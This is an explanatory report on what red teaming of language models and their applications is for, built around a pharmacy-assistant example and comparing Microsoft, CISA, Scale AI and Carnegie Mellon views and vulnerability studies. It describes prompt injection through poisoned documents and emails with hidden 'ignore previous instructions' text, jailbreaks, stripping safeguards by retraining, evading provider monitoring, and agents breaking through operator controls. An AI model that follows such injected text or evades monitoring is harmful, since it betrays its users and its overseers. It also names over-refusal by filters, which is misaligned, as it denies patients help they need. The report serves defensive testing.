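# The goals of red teaming large language models and the applications built on them

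## What is tested, and the three goals usually set

Red teaming means attacking or probing a system, as an adversary or an ordinary user would, to find out how it fails. Technology companies now do this to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to the products that other firms build on those models. Much of the published advice comes from Microsoft, which sells access to language models. Its red team had tested more than 100 of the company's own products by October 2024, according to Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025). Microsoft's guidance gives a red team three goals: to check that ordinary software security is in order, to find where the model's safety measures fall short for the product in question, and to report failures so that somebody fixes them.

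### From war games to chatbots

The name comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the US military of the Cold War, whose presumed enemy was the Soviet Union, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the formal term to as early as the 1960s. Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had red teams assess classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how attackers might abuse AI, suggested extending the practice to AI, and Microsoft founded its AI Red Team the same year. But when ChatGPT appeared in November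 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term, as Majumdar and colleagues recall. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to get harmful output from the largest models.

The meaning of red teaming has widened. Microsoft still defines a red team, in a list of security terms, as one that tries to hack a system "in a war game exercise". Gillespie and colleagues write that red teaming a language model increasingly also means provoking it into undesired or incorrect responses, because users may trigger hateful or biased text by accident as well as on purpose.

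### The parts of an application

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions. A patient logs in and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets and whether her next refill is ready.

The page she types into is the user interface. Behind it, ordinary server code checks her login, stores the conversation and assembles the text that will go to the language model. That text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which tell the model to keep to medicines and the pharmacy's services, not to diagnose, and to send anyone with chest pain to emergency care. (Microsoft often calls this the metaprompt in its documents.) The code then searches the pharmacy's library of leaflets and adds the passages on ibuprofen and on her tablets, known as the retrieved documents, so that the model can draw on them as well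 as on its training.

The whole bundle goes to the base model, which the pharmacy rents from a provider. The developer has also given the model tools, which are functions it can call. One looks up a prescription and another orders a refill. A model that can act through tools is an agent. Here the model first outputs a request for the patient's prescription record. The pharmacy's code runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model then writes the reply the patient sees. All of this together, including the model, is the application.

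The base model comes with a safety system, which consists mainly of safety training and content filters. In safety training, the provider teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Content filters are separate programs that check inputs and outputs for things such as hate speech and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* counts the training as part of the model and uses "safety system" only for the filters. The pharmacy receives both from its provider, and this report uses the term for both from here on.

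"Base model" has two meanings. Machine learning researchers often use it for a model that has only learned to continue text and has had no safety training. Such a model will readily continue a dangerous text, so showing that it does would teach nobody much. In its guidance, Microsoft uses the term for the model as the provider serves it to customers, with its safety training done. The same Microsoft overview tells developers to choose the "base model" that suits their system and to find out what its makers have done to reduce harm. This second meaning matters for red teaming an application, since the pharmacy's patients will be using the served model.

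### The three goals

*Planning AI red teaming*, a unit of Microsoft's beginners' training module for developers, *Introduction to AI security testing*, lists the goals. The first is ordinary security, which means a red team should ensure that "proper software security protocols are being followed for the application". The unit also states that using AI is no reason to ignore traditional practice.

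The pharmacy's site might fail in this way if it shows each prescription at a web address that ends in the prescription's number. If the code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the prescription is hers, anyone with an account could change the number and read about a stranger's illness. The language model plays no part in this failure, so improving the model would not fix it.

Something similar happened in 2025 to McHire, the site on which many McDonald's franchises screen job applicants with a chatbot called Olivia. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, found that the administration panel accepted "123456" as both username and password. They also found that slightly changing an application number opened other applicants' data, as ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald's Job Applications at Risk Due to Default Password* describes. This second flaw is known as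 an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The login belonged to a test account abandoned since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025). Krebs on Security (2025) put the number of exposed records at 64 million, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. A red team that only chatted with Olivia could easily have missed both weaknesses.

The next goal is for the red team to test the model for "gaps in the existing safety systems, given the context of your application". The context matters most here because providers aim their training and filters at harms that are serious almost anywhere, such as hate speech or help with violence. Suppose a father asks the pharmacy's assistant how much paracetamol syrup to give a small child, and it answers with twice the right dose. A filter for hateful or violent text would miss the error because neither the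 question nor the answer contains such text. A general chatbot could make the same mistake, but people use a pharmacy's assistant in order to act on its answers. Microsoft similarly says in its overview that inaccuracies are riskier in a summary of a doctor's notes than in a summary of online articles. The doubled dose is a safety gap, a harm that matters in a given application and that the existing safety system does not prevent well enough.

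The last goal is to "provide feedback on failures that testing uncovers in order to make improvements". A programme with excellent testers can still fail at this. Say one of them gets the doubled dose in March and types "wrong paracetamol dose, serious" into a spreadsheet. She leaves out the exact question and whether she used the website or sent it straight to the model. The developer tries a few similar questions, gets correct answers and closes the entry. In May a parent gets a wrong answer. The unit recommends that testers record the date, an identifier for the exchange where one exists, the input, and a description or screenshot of the output, and that reports make clear which route into the system the testers used.

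The unit then covers how an organisation should recruit testers, design and run the tests, and report results. It presents red teaming as something that complements systematic measurement but does not replace it. A red team shows that a harm can occur, and measurement is still needed to find out how often it does.

### The older list

An earlier guide, Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, states the goals on safety gaps and feedback in almost the same words. Instead of the software security goal, it includes a goal for developers to "identify and mitigate shortcomings in the existing default filters or mitigation strategies". A mitigation is any change that makes a failure less likely or less harmful.

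Default filters can let through something that the pharmacy cannot accept, or they can block too much. Testing for the first failure largely overlaps with the search for safety gaps. The second occurs when, for example, a patient who has taken her tablets twice by mistake asks how many would be dangerous, and a filter against self-harm stops the conversation. Refusing harmless requests like hers is called over-refusal, and it can do real damage in a pharmacy. The newer list does not mention filters by name, so a developer who works from it has to remember that a safety system can also fail by being too strict.

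The older guide probably left out software security because it deals with "responsible AI" risks, and its examples are harmful content such as hate speech, the glorification of violence and sexual material. Other people at Microsoft handled software security. Before the company released its Bing chatbot, dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing it for new kinds of risk, in addition to the product team's regular software security work, according to a 2023 Microsoft post about its AI Red Team. A pharmacy chain with two web developers may have no regular security work for the red team to add to. If it followed the older list alone, it could question the model for weeks without testing the software around it, for example by changing a number in a web address.

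### Security, safety and two kinds of user

People in the field use "security" and "safety" in conflicting ways. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the recipient recomputes to check for errors caused by noise. But an attacker who rewrites the message can also compute a matching checksum, so stopping her requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a thousand correct answers to ordinary questions are good evidence about an AI application's risk of accidents, but poor evidence about what a determined attacker could extract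 from it.

Lin and colleagues' examples of safety failures include wrong medical advice that stems from the limits of a model's training data. Their example for security is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. At the pharmacy, someone might add a document to the leaflet library with a line telling the assistant to recommend a particular supplement for every complaint. If a patient took that advice and fell ill, the security breach would have caused a safety failure, which Lin and colleagues accept can happen.

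Some sources divide safety from security differently. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as Lin and colleagues point out, counts malicious use among its safety risks. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* uses "red teaming" to cover both and sorts failures more by their result. It puts prompt injection and model poisoning under security, and harmful content and unfairness under safety, whoever provokes them. A jailbreak that produces hate speech is therefore a security failure if failures are sorted by whether someone attacked the system, but a safety failure under Microsoft's scheme. The difference matters little in practice if a test plan names both the harm it is looking for and the kind of person who might cause it.

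Who does the testing matters because attackers and ordinary users find different flaws. Traditional red teams consisted of people with an adversarial mindset and experience in security testing. Microsoft's guidance recommends including ordinary users as well, and the older guide specifies users who had no part in developing the product. *Planning AI red teaming* gives the example of a nurse, who might talk a chatbot into releasing confidential patient data in a way that would not occur to a security professional. Both groups can also find the same flaw. Because the pharmacy's prescription numbers are unchecked, a thief can try them one after another, and a patient who mistypes a digit can bring up her neighbour's prescription for antidepressants.

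### Who can change what

The pharmacy cannot repair everything its red team finds. Microsoft, in its documentation on shared responsibility, splits the work into an AI platform, an AI application and the use people make of it, and generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* places the model and any built-in filters on the platform side. How the application is configured, which data it draws on and which plugins it uses belong to the application. For the pharmacy, which rents a model and builds the rest, the division comes out roughly like this:

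| Part | Who can change it | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with its safety training | The provider | Better training on medical questions in the next version |
| Content filters | The provider, sometimes with settings for the developer | A looser self-harm setting for questions about accidental overdose |
| System prompt | The developer | An instruction to refer every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist |
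| Retrieved documents | The developer | Limits on who may add leaflets to the library |
| Tools | The developer | A refill tool that works only for the patient who has logged in |
| Code and servers | The developer | A check that each prescription belongs to the person asking for it |
| User interface | The developer | The official dosing table next to every answer about doses |

The division of responsibility depends on what the pharmacy buys. If it bought a finished assistant, the vendor would take over most of the developer's rows. If it ran its own model on rented machines, the pharmacy would also be responsible for the top rows. Microsoft advises that only organisations with deep expertise should build custom models.

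The doubled dose shows why the division matters. The error arises in the base model, which the pharmacy cannot retrain. The provider could, but is unlikely to do so for one pharmacy. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* explains that the model and its safety system are usually shared layers, with protections common to many applications. The developer, though, can have ordinary code, rather than the model, calculate the dose from the child's weight and a checked table. The red team can then test this calculator only in the finished application, because the rented model does not contain it.

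## Four views of what red teaming is for

Suppose the pharmacy asks four people to test its assistant before the dose calculator goes live. The first treats the assistant as software and looks for inputs that break it. The second imagines a child in hospital after an overdose and works back to the conversation that could have caused it. The third tries to make the assistant break one of the pharmacy's written rules for it. The fourth asks why a chatbot should discuss children's doses at all, and who at the company will act on the test results.

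Each approach has defenders in print. In practice, red teams often mix them, but the approach a team emphasizes determines what the team tests and how it judges whether a test went well.

### Red teaming as software testing

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) regards AI testing as a branch of software testing. Two of its officials, Spring and Bawa, argued for this view in the blog post *AI Red Teaming*, published on 26 November 2024 according to Baksh (2024) in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*. They define AI red teaming as a third-party safety and security evaluation. They treat it as part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI, which they in turn treat as part of the TEVV that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. (Verification checks a product against its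 specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose.) If they are right, a company that already tests its software well needs new tools for its testers but no separate process for AI.

Spring and Bawa answer three reasons for treating AI as a special case. One is that AI testers must worry about safety as well as security. They reply that many software testers must do so too, and give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which operations run. The pharmacy's site could have one too. If a patient requests a refill on her phone and her laptop at the same moment, both requests may check how many refills remain before either reduces the number, and she gets two refills where her doctor allowed one. A tester trying to reproduce this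 may click a fraction of a second too late and see nothing wrong. Spring and Bawa note that race conditions are often hard to reproduce and hard to trace to particular lines of code, which is also a common complaint about failures in language models.

The Therac-25 shows that lethal software failures are not new. It is weaker evidence that software testing works, since patients died before anyone corrected the flaw. Nobody could dispute the harm it did, whereas the harm from many AI failures is less clear. For example, whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving person does harm is often a matter of judgement.

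Another supposed difference is that AI systems need tests of validity and reliability, because they may be inaccurate or handle unfamiliar situations badly. Spring and Bawa draw a comparison with automatic braking in cars, whose designers have to allow for slippery roads, unexpected pedestrians and drivers who follow too closely. The designers consider how likely such events are, choose a safety margin based on the damage a failure would do, and test the finished system to check their assumptions. The pharmacy could plan its tests in much the same way, with misspelt drug names, weights in pounds instead of kilograms and parents who forget to mention the child's age. But patients can type anything, so the pharmacy can't list the inputs that matter as fully as a braking engineer, who can name most of them, such as speed and distance.

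The remaining reason is that developers usually let a language model choose its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Spring and Bawa answer that traditional software is unpredictable too, and they cite Rice's theorem from the theory of computation. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

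No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever shows a patient's record to a stranger. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P and write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then, if P finishes, shows a stranger the record. The new program leaks the record exactly when P finishes, so running the checker on it would tell us whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

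Rice's theorem supports CISA's argument less than it may seem to. It rules out a checker that works on all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular one. The pharmacy could write its prescription check simply enough to prove it correct. What the assistant tells a worried parent can't be proved correct in the same way, because there is no agreed formal definition of a bad answer. The theorem also has nothing to do with chance, since it applies to programs that give the same output every time. Spring and Bawa give a better example of how ordinary software can react wildly to a tiny change. NGINX, a popular web server, had a flaw that became known in 2021, in which changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of the machine.

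Experience since then fits both sides. More than 400 people attended a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the US standards agency NIST. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that investigators struggle to reproduce incidents because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Software engineers already face this problem with race conditions. But participants also said that traditional monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour, which suggests that renaming the existing tools is not enough.

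According to CISA, a red team should test an AI application the way security testers test other software, including with penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and configuration checks. The test succeeds if the developer learns how the system can fail or be exploited and can judge whether it is fit for purpose. Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires "some adaptation", but not a drastically different approach.

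CISA has since described some of what is new in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which it wrote with NIST and NSA for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance builds on existing cybersecurity frameworks but warns of "novel considerations", mainly because the agents act on their own and have advanced hacking skills. It covers incidents in which an agent breaks through its operator's controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker. An ordinary security test includes an outsider trying to get in, and perhaps a dishonest employee, but in these incidents the software itself is the insider threat.

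*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the security view, calling AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. Its main argument is that attackers will use whichever part of a system is easiest to exploit. A thief who wants the pharmacy's patient records might get them through the chatbot or by changing a number in a web address, so a team that tests only the model, or only the code around it, fails to imitate her.

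Sinha and colleagues support this with an earlier review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported the planning, scanning and vulnerability analysis that security teams carry out before they attack. The review covers only what people publish, and a company's AI red team may well scan its servers but leave that out of a paper about jailbreaks. Even so, the review suggests that each group of specialists leaves out half of an application.

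As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose borrowing practices from security. The red team and its host would agree on rules of engagement, covering scope, limits and reporting. They would describe particular attackers, including their aims and resources, based on real evidence, and focus on flaws that are both likely and damaging. Sinha and colleagues concede that AI systems pose risks to people's mental health that security teams have little experience of judging, that nobody can fully explain why a model failed, and that many of its vulnerabilities have no known fix. But security teams have dealt with unfixable flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry patches the known attacks where it can and adds layers of defence to make new ones harder to carry out.

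### Working back from the harm

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. These covered the 100-odd products already mentioned, some of which were models that customers reach through a cloud service and others finished applications. In 2021 the team looked mainly for ordinary weaknesses in application security. Over the following years, it also looked for harmful content in more of its operations.

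The team first asks what harm the product could do in the world, then works back to how somebody could cause it. The team narrows the search by considering the context in which people will use the product, as in Microsoft's guidance, and what the product is capable of. For example, some attackers disguise their instructions in an encoding such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A small model may not understand the encoding, so testing it for this attack would probably waste time. Greater capability can also increase the risk. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this may make them easier to jailbreak.

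The team describes a failure using a scheme with five main parts: the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the technique, the weakness that lets it work, and the impact. In the worked example, an assistant summarises a user's email. A scammer, who never accesses the assistant directly, sends the user a message containing hidden instructions telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant follows the hidden instructions and shows the link. The user, who trusts the assistant more than she would trust a stranger's email, clicks on it. One of the paper's case studies applies the same scheme to a chatbot that talks to a person in distress.

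| Part | Email assistant | Chatbot and distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises email | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | A scammer | A user in distress |
| Technique | Hidden instructions in an email | Long conversations in which testers play the user |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell its instructions from the text it is reading | Improper safety training |
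| Impact | Stolen data or malicious software on the user's computer | Harm to the user's mental health |

In the second case, the testers played several kinds of people, including one who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental health advice and one who spoke of self-harm. A security tester can usually tell whether she has broken into a system, but here someone has to judge whether a reply was kind, useless or dangerous. Microsoft is therefore writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the situations to act out, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort possible harms by severity.

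The distressed user is the best argument for this approach. She wants help and isn't attacking the system, so a team that started from a catalogue of attacks would have no reason to think of her. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when an attacker and an ordinary user get the same harmful content, the ordinary user's case is "probably worse". Presumably this is because the attacker was looking for it. They complain that most AI safety research nonetheless assumes an attacker.

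The scheme still reflects its origin in security. Microsoft takes many of its techniques from public catalogues of attacks, and the record of the distressed-user case lists "Defense Evasion" among the tactics, even though a grieving person is not evading any defences. The label does no harm in a filing system, but a pharmacy that copied the scheme would do well to start with its patients and use the attack terms only where they fit.

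Red teaming that starts from harm can also include conventional security. In one operation, the team used prompt injection to learn the names of an application's internal functions. It then used hidden instructions to produce a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed most of these steps. The team also found a familiar security flaw, an outdated component, in a video-processing application.

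On this view, an operation succeeds when it finds a harm that could really occur in the product's setting. Product teams are responsible for fixing what it finds, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect that work ever to end. They want security as a whole to raise the cost of a successful attack, ideally well above what the attacker stands to gain. This aim makes sense for a scammer, who has a budget, but makes little sense for the distressed user, for whom the only useful measure is how often she gets a bad reply and how bad it is.

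The paper reports on more testing of finished products than any other team's in this discussion, which gives it unusual weight, but it is also a company's account of its own work. It presents five case studies chosen from more than 80 operations, with no count of the failures found or of those the product teams repaired. The cases are good evidence that such failures occur, but not of how common they are.

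### Holding a product to its own rules

A red team that works back from harm has to decide what counts as harm. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) propose defining it by the product's safety specification, a statement of what the product should and should not do. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They argue that the many conference papers on red teaming language models have the wrong priorities, because the papers test models against abstract ideas of bias or ethics and under conditions that few real attackers would face.

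Wang and colleagues argue that no single definition of harmful output fits all products. A tool that helps novelists may need to write a hateful character's speech, but a maths tutor for children should not. Even general-purpose models differ in what their makers want them to refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the product (roughly what this report calls the application) and from the system, which also includes the product's users, staff and monitoring. They think a red team should try to make the product violate its specification.

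One rule for the pharmacy might be that the assistant may state a child's dose only if the number comes from the calculator. Two testers will then usually agree on whether a reply broke the rule. Wang and colleagues want researchers to know in advance what counts as a breach and how they will measure it. The measure can be more detailed than yes or no. Researchers used to search replies for keywords, and many now grade them against a rubric. Under the pharmacy's rubric, a doubled dose could count as far more serious than a correct dose that the assistant worked out without the calculator.

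*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats red teaming as part of assessing whether a system meets its specification. It describes red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but notes that red teams sometimes miss them, particularly where several agents interact.

The other half of the proposal is a realistic threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. This changes the tests considerably. Much research looks for a single message that makes a chatbot misbehave, but real users hold conversations, and models that resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages. Studies often give the attacker unlimited attempts, although a provider can patch the product or ban her. But an attacker who has her own copy of a model's weights, the numbers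 set during training, does not need a clever prompt, because she can remove the model's safeguards with a little retraining. For an assistant in office software, Wang and colleagues would have some testers act as ordinary employees and others as an intruder who has logged on.

They would also test the defences around the product. A provider can watch whole conversations, ban users who repeatedly ask for harmful things, and add new safeguards soon after someone finds a jailbreak. A red team should therefore try to do harm without the monitor noticing. By this unusual standard, a system can be acceptably safe even if a jailbreak works, provided that the provider catches it before it does much damage. Wang and colleagues limit this standard to harm that builds up over many requests or is not catastrophic. At the pharmacy, it would apply to a thief who tries one prescription number after another,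 since the site could lock her out after the first few, but not to the doubled dose, because a parent may act on a single answer.

Even with a clear standard, people can put too much trust in a failure rate, which depends on the attacks a team chooses to try. Wang and colleagues give the example of a team that makes one successful jailbreak and stops, and so reports that the model failed 100 percent of the time. If the same team also tries 99 jailbreaks that do not work, the failure rate drops to 1 percent, even though the model is exactly as vulnerable as before.

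An obvious weakness of this approach is that the specification may be bad. Wang and colleagues note that a company may profit from an AI product that is fun and addictive but harms some vulnerable users. Such a product could pass every test against the specification. Part of their answer is that testers should also look for harms the specification leaves out and report them to the developer. For instance, if a company has no clear policy on hate speech, its product may refuse some of it and amplify the rest.

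Wang and colleagues also fairly present the opposing case, that researchers studying AI's effects on society as a whole need a standard of harm that the developer did not write. They reply that people do not agree on one, which is true but does not make the developer's own standard right. A specification is most useful where its author and the people at risk want the same thing, as the pharmacy and its patients do about doses, and is much less reliable where their interests differ.

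### Questioning the whole project

Majumdar and colleagues think that most AI red teams begin too late, because by the time there is an application to attack, somebody has already decided to build it, chosen the data and settled how it will work. They see red teaming as critical thinking about all of these decisions, and finding clever ways to break a model as a small part of it. They would include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field along with the engineers.

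Majumdar and colleagues' framework follows a system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception the red team would ask the pharmacy whether it needs AI for this, since a printed table and a telephone number might serve parents just as well. It would also have the managers state what the assistant must never do. During maintenance it would check whether anyone would notice if the answers slowly got worse. At retirement it would ask what happens to the stored conversations, and to patients who have come to rely on the assistant. Majumdar and colleagues call this macro-level red teaming, and they want findings to pass both ways between it and the micro-level testing of the model. They are also interested in effects that no single reply reveals. For example, patients might gradually stop asking the pharmacist about things the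 assistant handles badly.

They also argue that, after red teaming, an organisation should track each problem, rank it by risk, make a change and check that the change has not caused a new problem. Without this, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They accept that the organisation may leave some problems unfixed, as long as it knows which ones. By their standard, a red team that persuaded the pharmacy to send all questions about infants to a human would have succeeded even if it never produced a jailbreak.

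Majumdar and colleagues still draw on the security view. They cite CISA when they recommend pairing red teaming with ordinary testing, and they want the AI field to adopt security's system for reporting flaws to everyone they affect. But they admit that security practice may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on people. They argue from history and systems theory and do not test their framework, so it is unclear how much more it would catch. Red teaming that covers everything from the business case to the deletion of data is also hard to distinguish from good management. The pharmacy's two web developers could not do all of it, but they could ask the questions about inception in an afternoon.

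Evidence for the charge of empty performance comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey by Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They chose six recent exercises from reports and news stories: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, DeepMind's tests of Gopher, two exercises by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. They also collected 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaks by searching academic databases and following up references, and they read the public comments that companies, campaign groups and individuals had sent to NIST about AI red teaming.

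They sorted the papers by method and by the kind of risk. People disagree about some risks, such as what counts as hate speech or whether a chatbot should explain how bombs work. Almost everyone finds other risks, such as leaking private information, unacceptable. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks, 19 only with agreed ones, 14 with both and 2 with neither. At the pharmacy, nobody would defend showing a stranger's prescription, but people could disagree about whether to say plainly how many tablets are dangerous, because the answer may reassure one patient and endanger another.

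Feffer and colleagues found that the stated purpose of the six exercises was often vague, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped that broad instructions would lead testers to explore widely, but some testers with little time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers reported six or seven months of red teaming before release. Only half of the exercises resulted in published specific examples of harmful behaviour. All six found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. It was often hard for an outsider to tell whether anyone had dealt with the problems properly.

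"Security theater" refers to measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every possible risk comes close to this, though they do not call red teaming itself theater. They also report that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Their evidence has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They could see only what companies disclosed, and companies may fix many problems privately. The finding that no exercise stopped a release is weaker than it sounds, because a company that withheld a model after a bad test might never publish a report. Fixing the problem and then releasing the model may also have been the right decision. The survey mainly covers tests of models, so it provides less evidence about applications like the pharmacy's.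 The complaint about vague purposes is better supported, because it rests on the organisations' public statements about their own aims.

Feffer and colleagues suggest a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the team should state which version of the product it is testing, which risks it is looking for, how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. Afterwards, it should state who will make each repair and how anyone will know that the repair works. The critics of theatre and the advocates of security testing partly agree on this approach. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which Feffer and two of his co-authors later helped write, uses rules of engagement to settle many of the same points in advance.

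### Where the views part

They disagree most sharply over whether conventional security methods are enough. CISA's officials think these methods need only some adaptation, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has objected to treating prompt injection as just another version of a familiar software flaw. Microsoft's example of a distressed user raises a different problem, because a security team could do its job perfectly and still not know whether the chatbot answered her well.

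People also disagree about whether results for a model carry over to an application. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks that work on a model alone may fail against a finished product, and that testing only the model misses flaws in the rest of the product. Sinha and colleagues add that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that the right controls can secure a system built from insecure components. Yet Wang and colleagues accept that a single jailbreak that works on many models can expose many products at once. If so, the pharmacy cannot simply ignore what others have found in the model it rents.

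Testers can usually reproduce and explain a security flaw, and they can readily judge how serious it is. But when a prompt produces a harmful reply, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, they may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked or which similar prompts would also work. They may not even agree that the reply was harmful. A written specification helps them decide whether a reply is harmful, but it doesn't resolve the other uncertainties. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, serve a different purpose.

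Finally, it is uncertain whether fixing what a red team finds makes a system safer. Feffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later, and only after publication did OpenAI make the attack less likely to succeed. Sinha and colleagues report that Google later released models with the same weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect break-fix cycles (repeated rounds of attack and repair) to make a system steadily harder to break, but they warn that repairs can introduce new risks.

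## Whether conventional software security still works for AI applications

CISA's officials and their British counterparts agree that AI applications need ordinary security, but they disagree on whether the methods that fixed older kinds of software flaws will also fix those that language models introduce. Public records of software flaws give some idea of how common each kind is, and a few tests of finished products show what each can lead to.

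### What the vulnerability records show

When someone finds a security flaw in open-source software, the maintainers often publish an advisory that names the faulty package, rates the severity and lists the affected versions. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched the advisories on GitHub for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" (a toolkit for building applications on language models) and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026.

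GitHub's advisories carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes. The most common label among the 295 was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. In an injection flaw, a program takes text from an outsider and runs it as code or as a command. Deserialization turns a saved file back into something a program can use, and if a programmer handles it carelessly, a doctored file can run code while it loads. Security engineers knew about all of these mistakes long before language models existed. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness, which is consistent with CISA's argument.

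But the labels could hardly have revealed a vulnerability that depended on the model, because they describe the mistake in the code and not how an attacker reaches it. One advisory concerns spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to a text-processing library. Its label, code injection, is correct because the package ran text from a template as code. But the label doesn't show that an attacker could reach this flaw through prompts and text that the model had generated.

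Shifat and colleagues therefore relabelled some of the advisories by hand. They set aside 35 that mentioned language models but affected unrelated packages, and drew 100 at random from the other 260. Two of them independently sorted these using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. They agreed on most and then discussed the rest. An advisory could fall under several risks. Forty-four involved the supply chain, where the danger comes from a component, model or data set that someone else made. Twenty involved excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permissions than is safe, and 18 involved prompt injection. Seven combined prompt injection and excessive agency with careless handling of the model's output. In these cases, the attacker's text changes what the model writes, the program passes this on unchecked, and a tool acts on it.

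The selection method partly explains why 44 of the 100 advisories fell under supply-chain risk. GitHub's advisories mostly concern packages that other developers build into their own products, so a flaw in one is nearly always a supply-chain risk for somebody. The method also helps explain why none fell under misinformation, since maintainers have no reason to publish an advisory when an assistant tells a parent to give a child double the correct dose.

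Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, counted only the flaws that an attacker cannot exploit without a language model. They started with 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 flaws in them from three public databases. Five researchers then traced how an attacker would exploit each one. Only 116 of the flaws involved language models, and 41 of those could not be exploited without the model.

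Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, had one of the 41 flaws. An attacker could get the model to write a malicious formula, which the program then ran as code. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a flaw in Transformers, a library for running language models, that let a doctored model file run code as it loaded. They do not count that flaw because the attack finishes before the model generates any text.

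The 41 flaws are 35 percent of the 116 on Huntr's list that involve language models. They are only 1.4 percent of all 2,888 flaws on the list, but most of those have nothing to do with language models, because the list includes general tools for machine learning and computing. The share is similar in the hand-labelled GitHub sample, where 29 of the 100 advisories involved at least one of the risks most closely tied to what a model does, namely prompt injection, careless handling of output and excessive agency. So the model's behaviour may matter in around a third of the reported flaws in this kind of software. The estimate is rough, because the two studies define the model's part differently, and both count only flaws that people found and reported in open-source code, which would exclude the pharmacy's own website.

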